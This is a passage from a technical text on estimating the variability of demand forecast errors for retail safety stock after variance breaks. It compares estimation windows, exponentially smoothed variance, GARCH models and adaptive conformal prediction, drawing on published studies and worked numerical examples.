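Huang and colleagues measured forecast accuracy but did not test whether the variance of the errors changed. Other researchers have studied that question, at first mostly with industry-wide data. Kanet, Gorman and Stößlein (2010), in *Dynamic "Planned" Safety Stocks in Supply Networks*, found that US industry could make significant savings by planning safety stocks that rise and fall with uncertainty. Stößlein, Kanet and colleagues (2014), in *Time-Phased Safety Stocks Planning and its Financial Impacts*, examined new industrial orders in the five largest European economies from 1985 onwards and concluded that changing variance was pervasive.

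Both studies support the idea that one safety stock figure may not suit every period, but they are weaker evidence about an individual item in a shop. Independent variation in single products largely cancels out in an industry total, leaving mainly the variation that products share, such as the effects of a recession. Orders to manufacturers also depend on how much stock their customers want to hold, so orders can become more volatile even if consumer purchases don't.

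Trapero and colleagues used simple exponential smoothing to forecast demand for 229 individual products, each with 173 weeks of data. They then tested whether large errors tended to follow large errors, which would mean that the variance was not constant. For forecasts one week ahead, about 28% of the products failed the test at the 5% level. About 5% of products with a constant variance would fail by chance, so the true share with a changing variance is probably at least a quarter. That estimate is rough because the errors of 88% of the products also failed a test for normality.

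The share rose to 92% for two-week totals and 99% for three- and four-week totals. These totals cover overlapping periods, which Trapero and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the increase. One exceptional week enters four consecutive four-week totals and makes all of them large, so large errors follow one another even if the weekly variance never changes. The one-week result is therefore the better guide to whether the variance of demand itself changed.

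Even that result does not show how many products had a variance break. A product fails the test if its demand becomes more variable and stays that way, but it can also fail if calm and volatile periods alternate. In that second case, the overall variance is still a fairly good estimate on average.

Changes in mean demand are also indirect evidence of changes in variance, because the two usually change together. Suppose an ageing product loses 40% of its sales. If its customers buy independently and in the same quantities as before, the variance also falls by about 40%. If the standard deviation stays in proportion to sales, the variance falls by 64%. Since most products decline for much of their lives, gradual changes in variance are probably common too. There is much less evidence of abrupt variance breaks in single items, and it comes mainly from the products of one manufacturer and from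 descriptions of the pandemic.

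## How long the window for a variance estimate should be

A planner who suspects a break can shorten the estimation window, the stretch of past data used for the estimate, but the estimate will be less precise. The best window length depends on how much the variability has changed, how long ago it changed, and how much more a stockout costs than surplus stock.

### Sampling error

Even if nothing changes, two years of sales will give two different estimates of the same standard deviation. With n independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true value, is about

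1 / √(2(n − 1))

and about two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth. The standard error is 20% with 13 weeks of data, 14% with 26, 10% with 52 and 5% with 208. Extending the window from 13 weeks to a year therefore removes ten percentage points of error, while another three years remove only five.

Heavy tails make the estimate less precise because the variance squares each error, so a few extreme weeks can dominate it. Excess kurtosis measures this tendency. It is zero for a normal distribution and higher when extreme errors are more common. A variance estimate from n errors is about as precise as one from n / (1 + excess kurtosis / 2) normal errors. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal but has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, and Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found that it best described the four-week errors for 6.5% of their SKUs. A sample of 52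 independent logistic errors is equivalent to about 33 normal ones, and the standard error is 12% instead of 10%. With an excess kurtosis of 3, the 52 errors are equivalent to only 21 normal ones, and the standard error is 16%.

The loss is greater when a planner estimates the variance of lead-time errors from overlapping totals. If weekly errors are independent, the correlation between four-week totals is 0.75 when they start one week apart, 0.5 at two weeks and 0.25 at three. This multiplies the sampling variance of the estimate by

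1 + 2(0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) = 2.75

A year contains 49 overlapping totals, which are about as informative as 18 independent ones. That is better than the 13 separate totals in a year, but the standard error is still about 17%, and reducing it to 10% takes around 140 weeks of data.

Overlap also makes estimates from short windows too low. Neighbouring totals resemble each other, so they vary less around their own average than around the true mean. Thirteen weeks of data give ten overlapping four-week totals, whose variance is on average 28% too low. This makes the standard deviation about 15% too low, compared with about 3% for a year of data.

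### The bias from old data

Old data reduce the sampling error of a variance estimate but bias it if the variance has changed. Suppose a planner has v1 pre-break errors with standard deviation σ1 and v2 post-break errors with standard deviation σ2, for a total of v = v1 + v2. The errors are independent and normal, and their mean is known to be zero. The pooled variance is the average of all v squared errors.

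On average, the pooled variance equals (v1σ1² + v2σ2²) / v. Subtracting the current variance, σ2², leaves a bias of (v1/v)(σ1² − σ2²). The squared errors also vary from week to week, with a variance of 2σ1⁴ before the break and 2σ2⁴ after it, so their average has a sampling variance of 2(v1σ1⁴ + v2σ2⁴) / v². The mean squared error of the pooled variance is the squared bias plus the sampling variance:

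(v1/v)²(σ1² − σ2²)² + 2(v1σ1⁴ + v2σ2⁴) / v²

Post-break data alone give an estimate with no bias and a mean squared error of 2σ2⁴ / v2.

A product might have 26 weeks of sales data from after a break and 156 from before it. If the standard deviation has not changed, pooling all the weeks cuts the mean squared error of the variance estimate to a seventh of what the new weeks alone would give. Pooling still gives the smaller error if the old standard deviation was between about 83% and 113% of the new one. This range narrows as new data arrive.

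| New weeks, with 156 old weeks | Old standard deviation, as a share of the new one, for which pooling has the smaller error |
|---|---|
| 13 | 76% to 118% |
| 26 | 83% to 113% |
| 52 | 87% to 110% |
| 104 | 90% to 108% |

If the standard deviation doubles, including the old data makes the variance estimate worse, even when the planner has only 13 new weeks. Smaller changes are harder to judge. With 26 new weeks, the limits of the range of ratios where the old data help are about one standard error from a ratio of 1, so a planner often cannot tell from the data whether the true ratio is inside that range.

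Keeping a few of the old weeks is a possible compromise. With 26 new weeks, adding even one old week raises the mean squared error if the old standard deviation was more than about 18% above the new one. If the old standard deviation was below the new one, the first old week always reduces the mean squared error, however low it was. This is because pulling the estimate towards zero also reduces its random variation, and at first this gain outweighs the added bias. But for safety stock, low estimates are more expensive than high ones.

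### The cost of a low estimate

By the calculation in the bagel example, a 98% target is right when a missed sale costs 49 times as much as a leftover unit. At that target, with normally distributed errors, underestimating the standard deviation by 20% raises the expected cost of missed sales and leftovers by 11%, while overestimating it by 20% raises that cost by 6%. If the estimate is off by 40%, the increases are 59% and 20%. Underestimates are more expensive because each unit removed from safety stock causes more missed sales than the last, while each extra unit of surplus stock adds about the same cost.

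For a similar reason, random errors in the estimate lower the average service level. With 13 weeks of data, an estimate one standard error too low reduces the service level by about three percentage points, while an estimate one standard error too high raises it by only 1.3 points. The table shows the effect for a 98% target and a one-week lead time.

| Weeks of data | Service level, estimate one standard error too low | Service level, estimate one standard error too high | Average service level | Factor from the t distribution |
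|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 94.9% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 2.30 |
| 26 | 96.1% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 2.17 |
| 52 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 97.7% | 2.11 |
| 208 | 97.5% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 2.07 |

The last column gives the remedy, which is to take the service factor from Student's t distribution instead of using the usual 2.05. A new error divided by a standard deviation estimated from a sample follows this distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, so the change restores the average service level to 98%. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues also cite earlier research in which small samples needed corrections that raised safety stock.

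With a 13-week window, the correction raises the factor 12% above the normal one. The sample standard deviation is on average 2% too low, so average safety stock is about 10% above what a planner who knew the true standard deviation would hold. If the standard deviation fell by 10% a quarter ago, a planner who pools 156 old weeks with the 13 new ones also holds about 10% too much. A fall of that size is therefore a weak reason to switch to a 13-week window.

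The t distribution allows for random error in estimating a constant variance, but it assumes independent, normal errors and does not correct the bias from old data. Suppose the planner has 26 new weeks and 156 old ones, and the old standard deviation was 85% of the new one. Pooling them gives a smaller mean squared error than using the new weeks alone. With the usual factor, however, the average service level is about 96.3% with pooling and 97.5% with the new weeks alone. Planners should therefore drop old data more readily than the mean squared error suggests after a rise in variability, and less readily after a fall.

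### High service levels

The higher the target, the rarer the stockouts that would show whether a safety stock is adequate. At a 98% service level and one replenishment cycle a week, a year contains about one stockout. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues calculate how many cycles a planner would need to estimate the service level by counting them. For a true rate p, a margin of error e and 95% confidence, the standard formula is

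n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With p = 0.98 and a margin of two percentage points, n is 188 cycles. They estimate that this requires three to four years of data, depending on lot sizes, while the company they studied uses one year. The three-year figure assumes frequent replenishment. At one cycle a week, 188 cycles take 3.6 years, but an item with a four-week cycle would need more than 14 years.

A margin of two points is also wide, since it allows the stockout rate to be anywhere from zero to 4%. If the margin equals the stockout rate, a 95% target requires 73 cycles, a 98% target 188 and a 99% target 380.

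Counting stockouts uses little of the information in the data, because a near miss and a very quiet week count the same. The standard deviation uses the size of every error. If errors are known to be normal, about 50 independent ones are enough to estimate the service level to within roughly the same two points. Counting needs 188 because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

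That assumption matters most in the tail, where data are scarcest. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues also fitted Weibull, Cauchy and lognormal distributions to four years of errors. They rejected these because the safety stock needed to deliver 98% of requested units (a 98% fill rate) was often far larger than any error on record. Even a long window may therefore contain too few extreme errors to choose between distributions.

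### When old data improve a forecast

Economists have studied the choice of window mostly for forecasts, not for variances. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, ask how far back the data should go to minimise the mean squared error of the next forecast. They show that including some pre-break data is often better than the usual practice of using only post-break data, even when the forecaster knows that a break has occurred.

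Their argument uses a regression whose predictors are independent of its errors. Extending the window further back before the break always increases the squared bias of the forecast, but it reduces the sampling error of the coefficients as long as the old errors were no more variable than the new ones. The best share of old data is therefore larger when the coefficients changed little, when the error variance rose at the break, and when few post-break observations are available.

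In the simplest case, the forecast is the average of past demand and the variance stays constant. If λ is the size of the level shift in standard deviations, their formula for the best share of old data in the window reduces to

1 / (2 × v2 × λ²)

With 26 new weeks and a standard deviation of 20 units, the best number of old weeks to include is about 24 for a shift of 4 units and only two for a shift of 10 units. Those two weeks reduce the mean squared error of the estimated average by just 4%. For a shift of 60 units, like that of the level-shift item, it is best to include no old weeks.

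*Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) improves on this by giving every observation in an old segment the same partial weight, whereas a window counts the latest old observations in full and ignores the rest. In the example with a shift of 10 units and 156 old weeks, the best combination weights the old average at 13% and the new average at 87%. This reduces the mean squared error by 13%, compared with 4% for the window. Both calculations assume that the planner knows the size of the shift.

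Including a few pre-break observations can also be worse than including either none or many. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of series linked by a long-run relationship. In one experiment with ten post-break observations, forecast errors were largest when the window included five pre-break observations. Errors fell steadily as the window lengthened further, and were smallest with the longest window, which included 100 pre-break observations. These systems are more complicated than the sales of a single item, but the result is a reason not to assume that a slightly longer window is always a safe compromise.

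### Choosing a window from past performance

The formulas require the date and size of the break, which planners rarely know. A fixed window length doesn't require this information, but it suits some changes better than others. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this by comparing windows of 40, 80 and 160 observations on a simulated relationship that changes over time. The shortest window gives erratic estimates, and the longest reflects the changes only after a long delay. The window of 80 does best in this simulation, but no length is best in general.

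Pesaran and Timmermann propose choosing the window length by cross-validation. The forecaster sets aside the latest part of the history, forecasts it repeatedly with windows that start at different dates, and picks the starting date with the smallest errors. The forecaster can also average the forecasts from all the windows, equally or with more weight on those that performed well.

They compared these methods in 5,000 simulated histories for each type of break. The forecast variable depended on its own previous value and the previous value of a second series. The table shows results for histories of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by that of a model estimated on the full history, so values below 1 are improvements. The last two methods use no estimate of the break date.

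| Change after observation 75 | Post-break data, date known | Post-break data, date estimated | Cross-validated window | Equal average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Effect of second series rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| Effect of second series rises from 1 to 2 | 0.369 | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Error standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 | 1.174 | 1.207 | 1.030 | 1.038 |
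| Error standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1.136 | 1.008 | 1.024 | 1.017 |

For the smaller change in the relationship, averaging did best among the methods that do not require the true break date. For the larger change, the break was easy to locate and estimating from post-break data did much better. Cross-validation was at a disadvantage here because it reserved the last 25 observations for testing and needed at least ten earlier ones for estimation, so every window it could choose contained at least 11 pre-break observations. A retailer with half a year of post-break data would face the same problem if it reserved half a year for testing.

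Cross-validation is even harder for a variance, because nobody observes the true variance of a given week. A planner could instead compare what missed sales and leftovers would have cost under each window. But at a 98% service level, a 25-week test period contains only half a stockout on average, so the result would depend on at most one or two weeks.

A different approach compares the estimates from shorter and longer windows. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations and a shift in the mean halfway through. The average of the last 250 differs from the average of all 500 by about half the shift. If the square of that difference exceeds a threshold, the method uses the shorter window.

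The same comparison works for a variance, which is an average of squared errors. Suppose an item's standard deviation doubled from 20 to 40 a year ago. The last 52 weeks give a variance of about 1,600 and the last 104 weeks about 1,000. If the variance had been 1,000 throughout, chance would typically produce a difference of about 140 between the two estimates, so the gap of 600 is clear evidence against the longer window. If the standard deviation had risen only from 20 to 24, the expected gap would be 88, and chance would typically produce a gap of about 68. The gap would usually fall below a threshold high enough to prevent frequent false alarms, so the old data would stay in the estimate.

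### Averaging over windows

Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, averaged forecasts from windows that all end at the latest observation but start at different dates, and worked out exactly how much this helps when the mean shifts. The newest observations appear in every window and the oldest in only one, so averaging gives recent data more weight without requiring an estimate of the break date.

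One study compared averaging over windows of 10 to 100 observations with using the full history of 100 observations. Any shift came 20 observations before the end. With no shift, averaging raised the mean squared forecast error by 0.7% of the error variance. With a shift of one standard deviation, averaging produced a gain of 35%. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the gain was only 0.8%, so the choice between the two methods mattered little.

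If the forecaster knew the break date, using only the 20 observations after the break was better than averaging for shifts of 0.4 standard deviations or more. If the forecaster had to estimate the date, averaging was still better for shifts of 0.75 standard deviations, and lost its advantage only at about one standard deviation. Much of the benefit of averaging therefore comes from avoiding mistakes about the date.

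The benefit was smaller on real data. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock market indices. Averaging over windows within the latest three years reduced the root mean squared error by 3.2% compared with using post-break data. Using the full history reduced it by 3.0%, and averaging was not significantly more accurate than the full history for any of the 20 series. Weekly returns are extremely noisy, so this is weak evidence about sales, where the level can shift by several standard deviations. The retail test of averaging described earlier adds little evidence, because its ten windows were nearly the same length.

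A planner can average variance estimates in the same way. For the item whose standard deviation rose from 20 to 40 a year ago, windows of 26, 52, 104 and 208 weeks give expected variances of 1,600, 1,600, 1,000 and 700, which average 1,225. The resulting standard deviation is 35, and a 98% target then gives an actual service level of about 96.4%, compared with 91% for the full history. Without a break, the standard error of this average would be about 7.5%, between the 5% of the full history and the 10% of a one-year window. Averaging reduces the error caused by a break but does not remove it, because half of the windows still contain data from before the break.

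### Different windows for the mean and the variance

Forecasts and safety stocks can need different windows. Pesaran and Timmermann briefly remark that when a series' mean stays constant while its variance rises, the best estimate of the mean uses all the data, but the variance of the forecast error should be the post-break variance, not a weighted average of the old and new variances.

The item with the doubled standard deviation shows why. Its average demand is still 100 units, and the old weeks are good evidence of that because demand was steadier then. Averaging all 208 weeks instead of only the 52 new ones reduces the standard error from 5.5 units to 1.8. But the old weeks are misleading about the variance, because including them lowers the estimated standard deviation from 40 units to 26.5. The planner should therefore use all four years of data to forecast average demand, but only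 the most recent year to set the safety stock.

The longer window for the mean also saves some stock. With a four-week lead time, an error in the estimated mean affects all four weeks. The standard deviation of the lead-time error is about 83 units if the planner estimates the mean from the new year alone, and about 80 if the planner uses all four years.

Old data can still help to estimate the mean after variability falls, but they help less. If the standard deviation had fallen from 40 to 20 units, the average of all 208 weeks would have a standard error of 2.5 units, compared with 2.8 for the average of the latest 52. Including the old weeks would make the estimate worse only if their variance had been more than five times the new variance.

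In the simulations where the error standard deviation rose from 1 to 4, the full history gave better forecasts than any other method in the table. But three quarters of its observations came from before the increase, so their overall standard deviation would be about 2.2. Safety stock based on that figure would give a service level of about 87% instead of 98%. A planner who chose a single window by forecast accuracy would therefore choose the worst one for setting safety stock.

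Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, also studied forecasts made soon after a break. In simulations based on US output and inflation, forecasts that used the full history did particularly well when nothing had changed or when only the error variance had. For actual US inflation after a break in the early 1980s, the alternatives had forecast errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than those from the full history. These results support a long window for the forecast but not for safety stock, because Hännikäinen did not measure the accuracy of any variance estimate.

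When a break shifts the level of sales but not their variability, the estimate of the mean depends almost entirely on post-break data. Weeks before the break are still useful for estimating the variance once the planner has subtracted each segment's mean.

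## Estimators that give recent errors more weight

A planner who doesn't know whether or when a break occurred can use an estimator that gives recent errors more weight than old ones. Data from before a break then lose influence as new errors arrive. The drawback is that the estimate fluctuates more by chance when there has been no break.

### Rolling windows

The simplest of these estimators is the variance of the errors in a rolling window, such as the last 52 weeks. Each week the newest error enters the window and the oldest drops out. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 20 to 40 units, the estimated variance rises by about the same amount each week and reaches its new value after a year.

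A single large error raises the estimate for as long as it stays in the window. Suppose an item's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, so it needs 41 units of safety stock for a 98% service level. A bulk order then causes an error of 100 units. With a 52-week window, the safety stock rises to about 50 units and stays there for a year. It then falls back to 41 in a single week, even if demand that week was normal. With a 13-week window, it rises to 69 units and falls back after a quarter.

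Seasonal goods need windows of whole years, because the size of their forecast errors often changes with the season. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found much larger forecast errors for bicycle rentals in summer, when demand peaks. Suppose the errors for sun cream have a standard deviation of 20 bottles in the quiet half of the year and 60 in the busy half. At the end of the quiet half, a 26-week window contains only small errors, so the shop starts the busy season with 41 bottles of safety stock when it needs 123, and its service level is about 75%. An 18-month window includes one half of the year twice, so the estimated standard deviation is 38 at the start of the busy season and 50 at the end.

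A window of one or two whole years gives a steady estimate of 45. This is still a compromise, because it produces a service level of about 94% in the busy season and almost no stockouts in the quiet one. A separate estimate for each season would fit both, but each estimate would use only half the data.

### The smoothed variance

The smoothed variance avoids the sudden drop at the end of a window by reducing the weight of each error gradually. Each week the planner calculates

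new variance = a × latest squared error + (1 − a) × old variance

where a is a smoothing constant between 0 and 1. Trapero and colleagues note that values between 0.01 and 0.1 are common. At 0.05, the latest squared error has a weight of 5%, the one before it 4.75%, and so on. The weight halves every ln(0.5) / ln(1 − a) weeks, which is about 13.5 weeks at this setting.

The precision of a weighted average depends on the sum of its squared weights. For a plain average of n errors this sum is 1/n. For the smoothed variance it is

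a² × (1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …) = a / (2 − a)

The smoothed variance is therefore about as precise as a plain average of n squared errors, where n = (2 − a)/a. This effective sample size is 39 when a = 0.05.

| Smoothing constant | Half-life in weeks | Effective sample size | Standard error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 199 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 34 | 99 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 39 | 11% |
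| 0.10 | 6.6 | 19 | 16% |

The standard errors assume independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero.

If the standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40, the true variance rises from 400 to 1,600. With a = 0.05, the gap between the estimate and the new variance shrinks by 5% a week on average, so after k weeks the smoothed variance is about 1,600 − 1,200 × 0.95^k. The table shows the resulting standard deviations and those from a 39-week rolling window, which is equally precise when the variance is stable. The service levels are for a 98% target and ignore sampling error.

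| Weeks since the break | Smoothed, a = 0.05 | Service level, a = 0.05 | Smoothed, a = 0.10 | 39-week window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 85% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 86% | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 88% | 25.1 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 89% | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 90% | 28.5 | 22.9 |
| 8 | 28.4 | 93% | 32.9 | 25.4 |
| 13 | 31.4 | 95% | 36.0 | 28.3 |
| 26 | 35.8 | 97% | 39.0 | 34.6 |
| 52 | 38.9 | 98% | 39.9 | 40.0 |

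The smoothed variance rises faster at first because it gives the newest errors the most weight. The windowed variance catches up later because it contains no old errors after 39 weeks, while the smoothed variance always gives them some weight.

The estimate adapts more slowly when variability falls than when it rises. If the standard deviation halves from 40 to 20, the smoothed estimate is still 27 after half a year, or 34% too high. Half a year after a rise from 20 to 40, it is only 10% too low. After a fall, the old errors are larger than the new ones, and squaring makes them dominate the average even when their weights are small. This asymmetry suits a planner who loses more from stockouts than from surplus stock.

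The bulk order has a stronger immediate effect than it does in a 52-week window. With a = 0.05, an error of 100 units raises the standard deviation from 20 to about 30 and the safety stock to 61 units. The effect on the variance then halves every 13.5 weeks.

A level shift also raises the smoothed variance while the forecast adjusts to the new level. For the item whose average demand rose from 100 to 160 units, the estimated standard deviation of the exponential smoothing errors rises from 21.7 to about 28 in the fourth week. By then most of the forecast's bias is gone, so much of the extra safety stock arrives after the weeks when it was most needed.

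The smoothed variance also works for lead-time errors, but is less precise. Trapero and colleagues update it every week with the latest lead-time total. Because four-week totals overlap, the 39 effective observations at a = 0.05 provide only as much information as about 15 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 11% to about 18%. The estimate also takes longer to reflect a break, because the first total made up entirely of weeks after the break is complete only four weeks later.

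### GARCH models and the pull towards a long-run variance

Economists often forecast changing variances with GARCH models (short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity). The most common version, GARCH(1,1), is

next variance = ω + a × latest squared error + b × current variance

where ω, a and b are constants that the analyst estimates from past errors. The smoothed variance is the special case in which ω is zero and b equals 1 − a. In other cases a + b is usually below 1, and the variance tends to return to a long-run value of ω / (1 − a − b). The sum a + b measures persistence, the share of any departure from the long-run variance that survives on average from one period to the next.

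The pull towards the long-run variance is useful when calm and volatile periods alternate. After a few turbulent weeks, the model's variance forecast falls back towards that value, which lowers the safety stock faster than a slowly smoothed variance would. After a lasting break, the pull moves the forecast towards the wrong value, because the long-run variance describes conditions that have ended.

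Suppose an analyst sets a = 0.1, b = 0.8 and ω = 40, which give a long-run variance of 400. The standard deviation of demand then doubles permanently, so squared errors average 1,600. The estimated variance v settles where v = 40 + 0.1 × 1,600 + 0.8v, which gives v = 1,000. The estimated standard deviation therefore stays near 32, below the true value of 40, and the service level stays near 95% however long the planner waits. The shortfall is slightly worse for a four-week lead time, because the model's variance forecast moves back towards 400 with each week of the lead time.

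Re-estimating the constants with new data raises the long-run variance. But if the analyst uses the whole history, data from before the break keep it low, as they do with the overall variance.

Ignoring a break also makes volatility look more persistent than it is. If the item with a standard deviation of 20 for 156 weeks and 40 for the next 52 has independent errors within each segment, its large squared errors still tend to lie near one another, because most of them come from the second segment. Over the whole history, the correlation between squared errors is about 0.15 at a lag of one week and still about 0.09 at 20 weeks. In a GARCH process with a persistence of 0.9, it would fall from 0.15 to 0.02 over the same lags. Matching this slower decline requires a persistence of about 0.97, although volatility has no persistence within either segment.

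Babikir, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Structural Breaks and GARCH Models of Stock Return Volatility*, looked for this effect in daily returns on South African shares from 1995 to 2010. They found variance breaks in December 2008 and July 2009. The estimated persistence was 0.989 over the full sample and almost as high in the 13 years before the first break, so these two breaks explain little of the persistence in this series. It was about 0.95 after the second break and zero in the turbulent months between the two, but the estimate of zero comes from only 144 days.

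When estimated persistence is high, variance forecasts return more slowly to the long-run variance, which helps if that long-run variance is outdated. However, safety stock also stays high for too long after a temporary disturbance.

### Tests on simulated demand and a manufacturer's products

Trapero and colleagues compared the smoothed variance and GARCH with two methods that give all errors equal weight and do not assume a normal distribution. The first, the empirical percentile, is the error that a given share of past errors did not exceed. The second, kernel density estimation, replaces each past error with a small smooth hump, adds the humps to form a distribution and takes the percentile from it. All four methods used errors from the same exponential smoothing forecasts. In each series, the first 20% of the data was used to fit the forecast, the next 50% to fit the variance methods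 and the last 30% to test them. The target service levels were 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

One experiment simulated 500 periods of normally distributed demand with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation that switched five times between 25 and 50. At similar levels of safety stock, the smoothed variance and GARCH led to slightly fewer backorders, the units of demand that stock could not fill. But their service levels were above the lower targets and below the highest one, while the empirical percentile gave service levels close to every target.

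The percentile did well because calm periods made up half of both the fitting data and the test data, so equal weights produced the right mixture on average. Equal weights would lose this advantage after a lasting break.

In another simulation, the variance followed a GARCH process. The GARCH method came close to the target service levels with little safety stock. The smoothed variance led to similar backorders but missed the targets by much more. In one example with a 95% target, the kernel method had about as many stockouts as GARCH during volatile periods, but the shortages were much larger. The kernel method also held more stock than GARCH during calm periods. A planner who counts only stockouts can therefore miss much of the benefit of a variance estimate that adapts.

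For the manufacturer's 229 products, the best method depended on the lead time. Each product had about 86 weeks of data for fitting the variance methods and 52 for testing. With a lead time of one week, the kernel method was closest to the target at every level except 90%. At 99%, it resulted in the fewest backorders, although with more stock. With a lead time of four weeks, GARCH was closest to the targets with a similar amount of stock, and the smoothed variance also did well.

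Trapero and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the errors. Adding up several weeks of errors brings their distribution closer to normal, so the share of products that failed a normality test fell from 88% at one week to 69% at four. The kernel method's flexibility therefore mattered less. Changes in the variance also became easier to predict, partly because neighbouring four-week totals overlap.

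That last source of predictability may not help with a new order, because the latest completed total shares three weeks with the total before it but none with the four weeks the order has to cover. A planner should therefore test any method using only totals that were complete when the order went out. The results are averages over all 229 products, so they don't show which method was best for products with a lasting variance break.

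### Evidence from financial volatility

Financial data offer more direct comparisons of long and short windows after variance breaks. Rapach and Strauss (2008), in *Structural breaks and GARCH models of exchange rate volatility*, found breaks in seven of eight US dollar exchange rates between 1980 and 2005. Allowing for breaks almost always improved volatility forecasts. Hasanov, Brooks and colleagues (2024) repeated the study under the same title with newer exchange rates and broadly confirmed its findings.

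Babikir and colleagues applied the same design to the South African shares, with much weaker results. They forecast volatility over the last 500 days of their sample, which included both breaks. The benchmark was a GARCH model that used all the data available at each date. The alternatives were GARCH models with windows half or a quarter as long as the initial estimation period, one that used only data after the last detected break, a smoothed variance, and a plain average of the last 250 squared returns.

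They scored the forecasts by the mean squared error of the variance forecast and by a loss for the forecast of the 5% quantile of returns. The second measure weights the distance between the return and the quantile forecast by 0.95 when the return is below the forecast and by 0.05 when it is above. A seller with a 95% target service level weighs missed sales against leftovers in the same proportion. The table divides each method's loss by that of the benchmark, so values below 1 are improvements.

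| Method | Squared error, 1 day | Squared error, 120 days | Weighted loss, 1 day | Weighted loss, 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, half-length window | 0.995 | 0.682 | 0.995 | 1.010 |
| GARCH, quarter-length window | 1.011 | 0.619 | 1.007 | 1.016 |
| GARCH, data after last detected break | 0.995 | 1.080 | 0.997 | 1.042 |
| Smoothed variance | 0.998 | 1.505 | 1.012 | 1.003 |
| Average of last 250 days | 1.290 | 1.888 | 1.262 | 1.188 |

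At the 120-day horizon, the quarter-length window reduced the squared error by 38%. By the weighted loss, however, it was slightly worse than the full history, and none of the alternatives was significantly better than the benchmark. The 250-day average did badly by both measures. The turbulent period lasted only about seven months, so a year-long average was too low at the start and too high afterwards.

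The window lengths do not suit sales data. The quarter-length window contained about 820 days, and the same number of weekly sales figures would take almost 16 years to collect. A retailer with three years of weekly data cannot estimate the three constants of a GARCH model nearly as well, which favours the smoothed variance with its single constant. The choice of loss measure matters for sales too, because a planner who compares variance estimators by squared error may pick one that does not reduce stock costs.

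Averaging over windows also had mixed results. Rapach, Strauss and Wohar (2008) found in *Forecasting Stock Return Volatility in the Presence of Structural Breaks* that it often worked well for share returns, but it did not beat the best single alternative in the South African data.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin by ranking past errors, without assuming a shape for their distribution. For a 98% target, the margin is roughly the value that 98% of past errors did not exceed. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but a variance break violates that condition.

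Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the ranking but adjust the percentile after every observation. Write α for the target rate of misses and α_t for the rate the method uses in period t. The update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next margin is the value that a share 1 − α_t of past errors did not exceed. With a 2% target and their step size of 0.005, a stockout lowers α_t by 0.0049 and widens the margin, while a week without one raises α_t by 0.0001. One stockout therefore offsets 49 weeks without any.

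Over a long enough period, the miss rate approaches the target however demand changes. If α_t falls below zero, the method sets an infinite margin. No outcome can miss it, so α_t has to rise again. If α_t exceeds 1, every outcome counts as a miss and α_t has to fall. Because α_t stays within narrow limits, the misses have to balance out. After T periods, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

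(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

This bound is very loose for a sales history. With a 2% target, a step size of 0.005 and four years of weekly data, it allows a difference of up to 95 percentage points from the target. Results will usually be much closer, but this isn't guaranteed. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound to 10 points, but a single stockout then moves α_t from 0.02 to below zero, and the method requires unlimited stock.

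Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 shares with a 90% target. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed close to the target for every share, even that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when a fixed percentile failed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version that adapts to changes in the size of the shift.

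The method is much slower with weekly sales and high service levels. If an item's standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40, the old safety stock of 41 units is too small in about 15% of weeks, so the first four stockouts take about half a year. By then the safety stock is close to the largest error on record, which would be about 53 units among 156 errors from before the break. The item now needs 82 units, which the method can reach only once large new errors have been added to the record.

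The method adapts slowly because it responds to a miss but ignores its size. Cho and Matteson analyse this weakness in quantile tracking, a related method that moves the margin itself up after a miss and slightly down otherwise. They prove that after a very large jump in volatility, a GARCH update comes closer to the correct margin at the next step than quantile tracking does, provided the first error after the jump is typical of the new volatility. The proof covers only that step, so GARCH's pull towards an old long-run variance remains a problem.

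Quantile tracking can adjust safety stock much more slowly than a smoothed variance. If it adds 4.9 units after a week with a stockout and removes 0.1 after any other week, it would typically take almost a year to raise safety stock from 41 to 60 units for the item whose standard deviation doubled. The smoothed variance with a = 0.05 would take about nine weeks.

Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, identify another cause of delay. Most adaptive methods keep each forecast error as first calculated. If demand changes and the model adapts, the record still contains the large errors from the transition. To avoid this, they recalculate all the errors in the window with the current model whenever new data arrive.

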